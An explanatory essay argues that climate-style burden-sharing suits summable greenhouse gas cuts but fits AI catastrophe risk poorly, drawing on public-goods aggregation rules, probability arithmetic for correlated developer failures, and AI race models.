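# Why climate-style burden-sharing fits AI safety poorly

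## Why does sharing out effort suit greenhouse gas mitigation?

Burden-sharing means dividing the effort or cost of a common task among countries, either by an agreed rule or by the countries' own pledges. It has shaped climate diplomacy since 1992, when governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Some diplomats and scholars now look to these treaties as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* recounts that the United Nations has also compared the two fields, arguing that in both, the costs fall unevenly and poorer countries need outside help.

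How far the parallel holds depends on how separate contributions combine into a total, which is a more basic question than who can afford what. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide from a Polish power station helps the climate as much as avoiding a tonne from forest clearing in Brazil. Negotiators can therefore treat the task as one large quantity and divide it.

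### Public goods and free riding

In economics, a public good has two properties: one person's use of it does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can stop others from using it. A lighthouse beam is the textbook example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use these properties to classify goods at the international level. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, since its owners can keep others out and each barrel can be burnt only once. Satellite networks are club goods, which many can share but from which the operator can exclude those who do not pay. Ocean fish are a common good, open to all but exhaustible. A stable climate is a public good, and it is global because its benefits reach people in every country.

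No one can exclude a country from a stable climate, so a country can benefit from one without cutting its own emissions. Economists call this free riding. Suppose there are N equal countries, and avoiding a tonne of emissions costs the country that does it c and brings every country, itself included, a benefit b. A self-interested country will avoid the tonne if b exceeds c, but the countries together gain if N times b exceeds c. When c lies between b and N times b, each country acting alone does nothing, although all of them would be better off if all acted.

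Suppose there are 100 countries, avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50, and every country gains $1 from each tonne avoided. A country that acts alone pays $50 and gets back $1. If all 100 avoid one tonne each, every country pays $50 and receives $100, a net gain of $50. But a country that stays out while the other 99 act receives $99 and pays nothing, so it is $49 better off than if it had joined in. That difference is c minus b, and in this simple case it is the same however many others take part.

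Real countries differ in size, which softens the result a little. A country that receives a fifth of the world's benefit from each tonne cut gets $20 of every $100, so it will make all cuts that cost less than $20 a tonne out of self-interest. A country that receives a hundredth will stop at $1. Chen and Zeckhauser tested a theory of this kind on governments' pledges for the Paris conference and found that larger nations pledged much more in proportion to their national income. Larger countries therefore have some reason to move first, but they still cut too little because they too ignore how their cuts benefit everyone else.

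Repeated interaction, however, makes the problem worse. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, models countries that both emit and invest in green technology over many periods. Each country has a strategic reason to emit more than it would in a one-off game, because the larger stock of gases it leaves behind will induce others to emit less later. It also has a reason to build fewer wind farms, because a country with few of them will foreseeably keep emitting, and its neighbours will find it worthwhile to cut emissions and invest in its place. The outcome without cooperation can therefore be much worse than in a one-off game, which is Harstad's argument for having an agreement.

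### How contributions combine

In the example above, the benefits depended only on the number of tonnes. Economists long assumed this was true of every public good, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. The rule by which separate contributions combine into the total amount of a public good is now called its aggregation technology, and three such rules matter most here.

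Suppose three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 units. Under summation, the overall level is the sum of all contributions, which is 9. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, which is 1. Hirshleifer compares this to a chain for which each person supplies one link. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution, which is 5, as when a community needs one great success and any member might achieve it.

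| Rule | Total from 5, 3 and 1 | Total if the smallest contributor adds one unit | Total if the largest contributor adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (sum) | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest-link (minimum) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best-shot (maximum) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

An extra unit of effort adds the same benefit under summation whichever country supplies it. Under the weakest-link rule it helps only if it comes from the country doing the least, and under the best-shot rule an increase this small helps only if it comes from the country doing the most. Asking every country for a little more would therefore be sensible under summation but would waste most of the effort under the other two rules.

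Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the earlier article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula that relates these rules. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and takes their weighted sum. If every weight is one, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others have zero, the result is the weakest-link rule. If the largest has the whole weight instead, the result is best-shot. Many real goods fall somewhere between these pure types, so the useful question is how unequal their weights are.

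The rule also affects how tempting it is to free ride. If a good follows the weakest-link rule and the others have each given 3 units, a country that gives 1 immediately cuts the total to 1 for everyone, including itself. If the good follows the best-shot rule and someone has already given 5, a smaller contribution from another country adds nothing, so each country waits for another to act. As these incentives suggest, Hirshleifer found that, compared with summation, underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule and more severe under the best-shot rule.

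Later writers applied the idea to relations between states. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives a chapter each to single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, his name for summation goods. Anomaly's 2009 review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, describes the three as a spectrum from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. Diverting an asteroid is at one end and eradicating polio is at the other, because a single country where the virus still circulates can undo the work of the rest. Slowing climate change is in between. It requires the participation of most large emitters, but Monaco and Montenegro could stay out with no noticeable effect on the atmosphere.

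Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, also classifies limiting greenhouse gas emissions under summation. He attributes free-riding to the fact that one country's contribution is a perfect substitute for another's. Burden-sharing relies on the same property. Because a tonne cut by one country can replace a tonne cut by another, countries can divide the work in any way they like, but each can also hope that others will do its part.

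### Why mitigation is close to a sum

Winds carry carbon dioxide around a hemisphere within weeks and across the equator in about a year, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. It mixes through the atmosphere long before it has done most of its warming, so a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, comes down within days, mostly downwind of the chimney, so cutting a tonne upwind of a forest protects it more than cutting a tonne on the far side. Sandler classes acid rain as a weighted sum for this reason, and negotiators who deal with it need to know who pollutes whom, which climate negotiators do not.

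A second convenient feature of carbon dioxide is that the warming it causes is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. Each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, so more stays in the air, and the two effects nearly cancel. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The world emits some 40 gigatonnes a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C.

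This proportionality turns a temperature limit into a quantity. For an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the same IPCC report put the remaining budget at about 1,350 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020. The figure is uncertain and depends on what happens to other gases, but it is a single total for the whole world, which makes it very well suited to being divided among countries. Each tonne that one country emits leaves one fewer for the rest.

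Harstad's model has the same structure. The stock of greenhouse gases in each period equals what remains of the previous period's stock plus the sum of all countries' emissions in the current period. Every country's emissions have equal weight in that sum.

Different greenhouse gases do carry different weights. Methane traps far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, but most of it leaves the air within a couple of decades. To add the gases together, analysts use "global warming potentials" to convert each into its carbon dioxide equivalent, as LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required* explains in presenting emissions from 1970 to 2010, about three quarters of which were carbon dioxide. The conversion rate is partly a convention, since methane counts for much more over 20 years than over 100. But once negotiators have settled on a rate, it is the same for methane from New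 Zealand as for methane from Nigeria. Burden-sharing needs emissions to be weighted equally across countries, but not across gases.

### Where the cuts happen and who pays

If a tonne of emissions counts the same everywhere, where to make cuts is a separate question from who should pay for them, though people tend to confuse the two. Cuts should be made wherever they cost least, and who pays is a matter of fairness.

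Suppose two countries must together avoid 20 tonnes of emissions and agree to take on 10 each. Avoiding a tonne costs $20 in the first country, which still runs old coal plants, and $80 in the second, which closed its coal plants years ago. If each country makes its cuts at home, the first spends $200 and the second $800. Suppose instead that the first country avoids all 20 tonnes, for $400, and sells 10 of them to the second at $50 each. The effect on the atmosphere is the same, but each country is $300 better off. The second spends $500 instead of $800, and the first makes $100 instead of spending $200.

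Suppose next that the second country is much richer, and both governments agree that it should bear the whole burden. It now owes 20 tonnes of cuts and buys them all from the first country at $50 a tonne, for $1,000. The first country spends $400 as before and ends up $600 ahead. The split has changed completely, but the cuts still take place in the same coal plants, at the same real cost of $400.

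In general, the cheapest way to achieve a given total cut in emissions is for each country to cut until the last tonne costs the same everywhere. This is true regardless of who pays, so governments can settle that separately, through the way they allocate emission allowances or through direct transfers, and then use trade to make the cuts where they are cheapest. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could trade parts of their national allowances with one another and buy credits from projects in developing countries. The Paris Agreement also lets one country count cuts it has paid for in another, provided the seller does not count them too. Direct transfers run through bodies such as the Green Climate Fund, and in 2024 developed countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035.

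The separation is harder to achieve in practice than in theory. A credit represents a tonne of cuts only if the cut would not have happened without the payment, and buyer and seller both have an interest in claiming that it would not. A fair split may also require larger payments than voters in rich countries will accept. Sandler notes a result from the theory of voluntary provision that if income moves from one contributing country to another, the total supply of the good stays the same, because the giver cuts back by as much as the receiver adds. A transfer between two countries that already contribute therefore seems to help the climate only if it is tied to emissions cuts. However, none of these difficulties arises from a difference between one country's tonnes and another's.

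The Framework Convention's principle for a fair split is common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share the duty to protect the climate, but how much each owes depends on its responsibility for the problem and its means. The principle does not give a formula for each state's share, and proposals for one mostly draw on three ideas.

The first principle is that countries should pay in proportion to their past emissions, just as a polluter has to clean up. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the countries of the Global North have used more than three times their share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of the world's people have contributed less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. Critics object that much of the pollution was emitted before anyone knew it was harmful, and that the people who caused it are dead. Defenders reply that those people's descendants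 still enjoy the wealth it produced.

The second idea is ability to pay, meaning that those with the highest incomes should contribute the most, regardless of their past emissions. The third divides the emissions the world can still allow equally among all people, so a country's allowance depends on its population.

Dividing the effort by past emissions, income or population can give very different results. In an invented example, a world of three countries must halve its yearly emissions from 40 gigatonnes to 20. Country A is rich and industrialised early. It emits 12 gigatonnes a year and accounts for 60 per cent of past emissions, 55 per cent of income and 10 per cent of population. Country B is large and growing fast. It emits 20 gigatonnes and accounts for 25 per cent of past emissions, 35 per cent of income and 40 per cent of population. Country C is poor and populous. It emits 8 gigatonnes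 and accounts for 15 per cent of past emissions, 10 per cent of income and 50 per cent of population.

| Sharing rule | Cut owed by A (gigatonnes) | Cut owed by B (gigatonnes) | Cut owed by C (gigatonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Ability to pay | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Equal per person | 10 | 12 | −2 |

Under the equal-per-person rule, C receives an allowance of 10 gigatonnes, which is 2 more than it emits, and can sell the difference. B's bill under one rule is more than twice its bill under another. Differences like these explain why negotiators have never agreed on a formula. But each row of the table adds up to the same 20 gigatonnes, so the choice of rule affects money and fairness but makes no difference to the climate, as long as the countries reach the total.

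### From negotiated targets to self-chosen pledges

In the Kyoto Protocol, countries tried to settle their shares of the effort by bargaining. Industrialised countries agreed to bring their joint emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average over 2008 to 2012, and negotiated individual targets. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. Russia only had to hold its emissions steady, and Australia was allowed to increase its emissions by 8 per cent. The negotiators put differentiated responsibilities into effect by giving developing countries no targets. A country that exceeded its target was to make up the excess in the following period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent of that excess.

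Free riding undermined this design. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and so escaped the penalty. According to Anomaly, Barrett attributes the failure to the Protocol binding only the 38 wealthiest countries. More than 150 others could look on, and the 38 had no assurance that their own efforts would be enough. Barrett contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer, which is also a summation good. Once enough countries had joined that treaty, its parties imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or failed to comply, and nearly every state ended up joining. Anomaly finds this explanation plausible but incomplete, since it doesn't explain why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. Part of his answer is that cheap substitutes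 existed for the ozone-depleting gases but not for fossil fuels, so limiting greenhouse gases was much more expensive. He also points to the heavier burden that higher energy prices place on poor countries, and to political pressure from energy firms. The contrast also shows that although negotiators can divide the work when efforts add up, they still need a way to make each country do its share.

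Theory gives little reason to expect a demanding treaty to keep many members. In a standard model of participation that Harstad reviews, a country weighs the cost of joining against the influence it gains over the other members, and at most three countries join. That result depends on simple assumptions, and larger coalitions are possible in Harstad's own richer version, where countries also choose how long a treaty should last. Still, the result points to a tradeoff between how much a treaty asks of each member and how many countries join. Asking less of each member can bring in enough additional members to be worth it.

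Governments took the broad route in steps. At Copenhagen in 2009, they failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto with binding targets and listed voluntary pledges instead. The Paris Agreement formalized this approach. Each party sets its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, renews it every five years, and is expected to go further each time. The parties report their progress in a common format and assess their collective progress every five years. A compliance committee exists but cannot punish parties. Scholars call this arrangement pledge and review. As Harvard International Review observes, the chief legal duty is to submit a pledge, and achieving it is a matter of political expectation and reputation.

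More than 190 parties have joined the Paris Agreement. Governments still disagree about which rule should divide the effort, but this no longer blocks the agreement, because each government applies the rule it prefers and explains why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious. However, this approach doesn't guarantee an adequate total, and the pledges so far fall short of what the agreed temperature goals require.

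This design depends heavily on the fact that countries' emission cuts add up. Analysts can convert most of the pledges into tonnes, sum them, and compare the total with the quantity that a temperature limit allows. A weak pledge leaves a gap of known size, which others can fill. When a large emitter withdraws, as the United States has done more than once, the other countries lose its contribution, but their own cuts still count in full. If mitigation followed the weakest-link rule, one such withdrawal would have made the other pledges pointless.

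### Concentrated emissions and tipping points

Emissions are spread very unevenly, which complicates this picture. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, gave China 23 per cent of the world's net emissions and the United States 12 per cent, and China's share has grown since. A handful of governments matter more than all the others because they have more tonnes to cut. Each tonne they cut still has the same effect as a tonne cut anywhere else. Keohane and Victor note that global public goods are easiest to provide when one dominant country or a small group takes the lead. They conclude from their figures that no such group can solve the climate problem, because the two largest emitters account for only about a third of emissions.

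Countries can make up for one another's emissions only up to a point. If emitters responsible for a third of the total never cut anything, the rest could eliminate at most the other two thirds. Warming from carbon dioxide would then continue, since it stops only when net emissions reach zero. The closer the world gets to zero, the less other countries can compensate for those that refuse to cut, unless they remove carbon dioxide from the air. At that stage mitigation begins to resemble a weakest-link good slightly, although a tonne removed in one place still offsets a tonne emitted in another.

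The second complication is that damage does not rise smoothly with warming. Beyond some temperature, parts of the climate system may pass tipping points and shift in ways nobody can reverse on a human timescale. The usual examples are the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Tipping points give mitigation some features of a threshold good, which Sandler defines as one whose benefits arise only once total contributions pass a certain amount.

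A threshold can even make cooperation easier, if countries know where it lies. Suppose ten countries must each make a cut that costs 50 to avert a catastrophe that would cost each of them 400. If nine have made their cuts, the tenth will make its own without a treaty to force it, because spending 50 saves it 400. The countries need only be confident that the others will act. But if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, the tenth country's cut may lower the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 20 to it. Since the cut costs 50, the country will free ride instead. Scientists can give only wide ranges for the real tipping points, so the second case is much closer to reality.

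Neither complication changes how tonnes combine, because the damage depends only on the world's total emissions. Damage may rise steeply in places and may jump at a threshold, so the harm from one more tonne depends on the total so far, and a tonne emitted near the threshold is far more dangerous than one emitted well short of it. But at any given moment, an extra tonne does the same additional harm whether it comes from Texas or Gujarat. Any country that avoids a tonne moves the world the same small distance back from the threshold.

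What an effort achieves does depend on who makes it and how. A country that spends money on an early generation of solar panels or batteries may bring down their price for everyone, and its effort will then save many more tonnes of emissions abroad than appear in its own accounts. A country that burns less oil may lower the world price and lead others to burn more, which offsets part of its cut. But the result in each case is still a number of tonnes more or fewer in the atmosphere, and climate treaties divide the work in tonnes.

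## How do the dangers from separate AI developers combine?

Climate negotiators divide up emissions cuts, measured in tonnes. For catastrophic AI accidents, the nearest equivalent to emissions is each developer's probability of causing one, which its precautions reduce. Whether small reductions by many developers can replace a large reduction by a few depends on how these probabilities combine.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

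Suppose that n developers build AI systems over the next decade. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in that time. A catastrophe here means a single event that harms people everywhere, such as losing control of a very capable system. Assume for now that the developers are independent, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another.

Simply adding the chances would give too high a figure, because it would count twice any future in which two developers both fail. It is easier to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Developer i gets through the decade safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. Since the developers are independent, the chance that all of them do so is the product of these numbers. The chance of at least one catastrophe, P, is whatever remains:

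P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Mathematicians shorten this to P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means "multiply together for every developer".

In an invented example, one developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two have a 5 per cent chance each, and twenty small ones have a 0.1 per cent chance each. The chance that none of the 23 causes one is 0.9 × 0.95² × 0.999²⁰, or about 79.6 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20.4 per cent.

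| Change | Total risk | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | – |
| All twenty small developers remove their risk entirely | 18.8% | 1.6 |
| Every developer cuts its own risk by a tenth | 18.5% | 1.9 |
| The riskiest developer alone halves its risk | 16.0% | 4.4 |

Eliminating all risk from the twenty least risky of the 23 developers would reduce the total risk by less than half as much as halving the risk from the riskiest one. An equal proportional cut by everyone does little better, and most of its effect comes from the three riskiest developers. The other twenty account for less than 0.2 points of the 1.9-point reduction.

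### Do small risks simply add up?

A defender of burden-sharing can object that this example shows only that contributions differ in size, not that they combine differently. The plain sum of the 23 probabilities is 22 per cent, close to the correct 20.4. Adding double-counts cases where two failures occur in the same decade, but these are very rare when the probabilities are small. Engineers rely on this in fault-tree analysis, which works out how combinations of component failures can bring down a whole system. According to Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, adding the probabilities is accurate if all the basic events are improbable, and a more refined formula improves the answer negligibly.

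If the total risk is close to the sum of the developers' separate risks, cutting one developer's risk by a percentage point reduces the total by about as much as cutting another's. In the invented example, lowering the riskiest developer's risk from 10 to 9 per cent reduces the total by 0.88 points. Lowering one of the middle two from 5 to 4 per cent reduces it by 0.84. If ten of the small developers each eliminate their 0.1 per cent risk, also one point altogether, the total falls by 0.80. The largest and smallest of these reductions differ by about a tenth, and the gap would be narrower if all the risks were smaller.

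Independent risks can be added exactly if they are expressed as cumulative hazard, H, which is how Gan (2026) measures danger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The probability of catastrophe is then P = 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent. In the invented example, the riskiest developer contributes a hazard of 0.105, the middle two 0.051 each and the small ones 0.001 each. These add up to 0.228, which again gives a probability of 20.4 per cent.

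The objection is therefore right about expected risk. If a foundation could remove a point of risk from several small developers for less money than from a large one, it should spend on the small ones. In the formula, a point of risk from a small developer counts for no less than a point from a large one.

The approximation fails when individual risks are large. Suppose three developers each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the total falls by only 12.5 points, to 75 per cent, because the other two would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway. One developer's caution therefore reduces the total risk more when the others are cautious too.

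Spending on the worst risk also becomes more important when humanity has to survive every risk. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give the example of two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the lower probability from 4 to 9 per cent gives a 3.6 per cent chance of surviving both, whereas raising the higher one from 40 to 80 per cent gives only a 3.2 per cent chance. In their experiments, with 2,072 participants in total, people put too little of a fixed budget into the risks they were least likely to survive.

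But few people would claim that every developer's risk is as high as 50 per cent, so a reply to the objection must also work for small risks. One such reply is that a developer can remove only its own risk. The twenty small developers can lower the total by 1.6 points at most, while the riskiest can lower it by 8.8 on its own. The defender may answer that the same is true of Monaco's emissions, and so far the difference is only one of degree. But Monaco can also pay for cuts in a country with many coal plants, and the buyer and seller can count the tonnes. A small developer that paid a large one to be more careful would need a way to tell how much risk the money had removed.

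No one can measure the risk from an AI developer the way they measure tonnes of emissions. To estimate emissions from a power station, an official multiplies the fuel it burns by the fuel's carbon content. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no frequency to count. A developer with a 10 per cent risk of causing one over a decade will get through that decade safely nine times out of ten, so a safe decade hardly distinguishes it from a developer with a risk of 0.1 per cent. Published figures for the total risk are mostly judgments. Gan takes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, repeats the main calculations with 25 per cent, and warns that neither is an estimate. Converted to hazard, the unit in which risks from separate developers add, 75 per cent is 1.39 and 25 per cent is 0.29, a nearly fivefold difference.

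The harm from an AI catastrophe also arrives all at once. If countries deliver nine tenths of a promised cut in emissions, they avoid roughly nine tenths of the warming the full cut would have prevented. If developers remove nine tenths of a 20 per cent risk, the world still faces a 2 per cent chance of the whole catastrophe, and otherwise escapes it altogether. Expected harm falls by the same proportion in both cases, but a shortfall is harder to correct with AI. Governments can observe that emissions are too high and cut more later, whereas a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again. Smaller accidents may give some warning if they have the same causes as the large one would.

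### When failures have a common cause

Treating developers' failures as independent is a strong assumption, because developers train their systems in similar ways, hire from the same small group of specialists, and buy chips and cloud services from the same suppliers. If a method has a hidden flaw, several developers' systems will have it. Their failures are then correlated, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another more likely.

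The effect of correlation on the combined risk can only be judged alongside each developer's own probability of causing a catastrophe. If those probabilities stay the same, at least one catastrophe is less likely when failures are correlated than when they are independent, because correlated failures tend to happen together. *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, by the software company PTC, gives an engineering example. Three combinations of faults, any of which would bring down a system, have probabilities of 10, 5 and 6 per cent. Their sum is 21 per cent and the independence formula gives 19.63 per cent, but the exact probability of system failure is 18.55 per cent because the combinations overlap.

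The total risk, meaning the chance that at least one developer fails, can't be lower than the largest individual risk or higher than the sum of all of them. In the invented example with 23 developers, it must therefore lie between 10 and 22 per cent. At the lower limit, the smaller developers fail only when the riskiest one also fails, so reducing their own risk doesn't lower the total. At the upper limit, no two developers fail together, so cutting any developer's risk by one percentage point cuts the total by the same amount.

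The difficulty of the technical problem may be a common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise the chance is zero. Each developer's overall risk is therefore 10 per cent, and for twenty developers the independence formula would give a total of 88 per cent. The correct figure is 49 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the systems are not hard to control and no developer causes a catastrophe. Learning more about the difficulty of the problem would change the risk estimate for every developer at once.

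A shared component also changes who can reduce the risk. Suppose three developers use the same purchased tool to detect dangerous behaviour in their systems. The tool has a 6 per cent chance of containing a flaw that will lead to a catastrophe at every developer that uses it. Each developer also has a separate 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through its own mistakes. Each developer's overall risk is then 9.8 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of the three is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96³, or 16.8 per cent.

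If one developer replaces the tool with a sound one, its own risk falls from 9.8 to 4 per cent. The total stays at 16.8 per cent, because the flaw, if there is one, will still cause a catastrophe at the other two. The total falls to 11.5 per cent only when all three have replaced the tool. The supplier could lower it by the same amount by repairing the tool once. Removing a point of risk from one developer therefore does not always lower the total as much as removing a point from another, even when all the probabilities are small.

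Shared flaws do the most harm when safeguards are supposed to back each other up. If two checks each miss a dangerous system one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If they have the same blind spot, both may miss it as often as one time in ten, in which case the second check adds nothing.

### When the winner's caution decides the outcome

In the examples so far, the risk from each developer's own mistakes was fixed. But a developer that fears losing to a rival may skip precautions, so one developer's conduct affects another's risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also leave less time for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

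*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the outcome depends only on that team's safety level, with its system succeeding with probability s and causing a disaster with probability 1 − s.

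A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, an enmity of 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The last assumption is that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

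Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, in the extra cases it wins. That makes a benefit of se × ε/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium, the benefit and the cost are equal, so

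s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

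| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

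When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, the safety level equals the lead, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the third team drops out, nothing changes. If the second drops out, the lead grows to 1.1 and the leader chooses complete safety. The runner-up's presence in the race therefore greatly increases the risk, although its own precautions don't affect the outcome.

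These results depend on the assumption that one team wins and everyone else's system is harmless. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety procedures moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Because the developer bears part of the harm itself, it has a reason for caution that it lacks when the harm spreads to everyone.

### Does shared danger restrain a race?

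Self-interest might slow the race if a catastrophe would ruin the winner as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) keeps the rule that the winner's safety level decides the outcome, but allows the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the gain from winning. In that model, a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If losing control were five times as bad as winning is good, even a certain victory would be worth only 0.85 − 5 × 0.15, or 0.10, and a moratorium would start to look attractive to each side.

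*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. A catastrophe would strike both sides whoever caused it, so the risk of one doesn't affect either side's choice between moving first and letting its rival do so. Each side still fears that the rival will get there first. This argument is strong if the rival will go ahead regardless and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the first condition. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so the choice is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

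Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. Shared danger can therefore restrain a race, but the firms must recognise it and expect each other to respond.

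Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities makes a disaster more likely, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because the models allow different numbers of moves. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this prospect makes speeding up less attractive in the first place. AI developers revise their plans as rivals release new systems, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, although it covers only two firms.

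Gan's model shows how competition can matter even when each laboratory's danger simply adds to the total. Three laboratories share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize, which is more likely to go to a laboratory that arrives early. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable. The model covers the period from the arrival of an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

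| How the laboratories choose their speed | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each for itself, competing for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each for itself, with the prize awarded regardless of speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

In the middle row, each laboratory still ignores the danger it creates for the other two, as free riders do in climate policy. This alone doubles the chance of catastrophe compared with a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for the much larger rise to 75 per cent. But the contest's importance is partly built into the model, because Gan sets its strength so that the laboratories race at an assumed speed. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the total difference when it is removed first, as shown here, but only 39 per cent when the free riding is removed first.

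In the same model, a safety improvement can't be treated as a fixed reduction in risk, because the laboratories respond to it by going faster. If safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge and the laboratories kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. With their response, it falls only to 66 per cent. One laboratory slowing down alone also can't achieve what all three could by slowing down together. Its rivals only partly match a large cut in its speed, and they may even speed up after a small one, depending on the size of the prize.

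### Which rule applies?

Summation, weakest-link and best-shot, the three rules for combining contributions, each fit some of these cases.

| Case | Nearest rule | Whose action lowers the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent developers with small risks | Summation, counted in points of risk | Any developer's, up to the risk it has |
| A shared flaw that every user must fix for itself | Weakest-link | The last user's to fix it |
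| A shared flaw that one supplier can fix for all | Best-shot | The supplier's |
| A race between equally capable teams | Weakest-link | The least careful team's |
| A race with a clear leader | None of the three | Mainly the leader's |

When developers' risks are independent, their contributions to safety roughly add up, but only if each contribution is measured as a reduction in risk. If contributions are measured in hours or money spent on safety, the total is closer to a weighted sum, because the same work may remove far more risk at one developer than at another. In a race between equally capable teams, only their precautions differ, so the least careful team scores highest and the outcome depends on the smallest contribution to safety.

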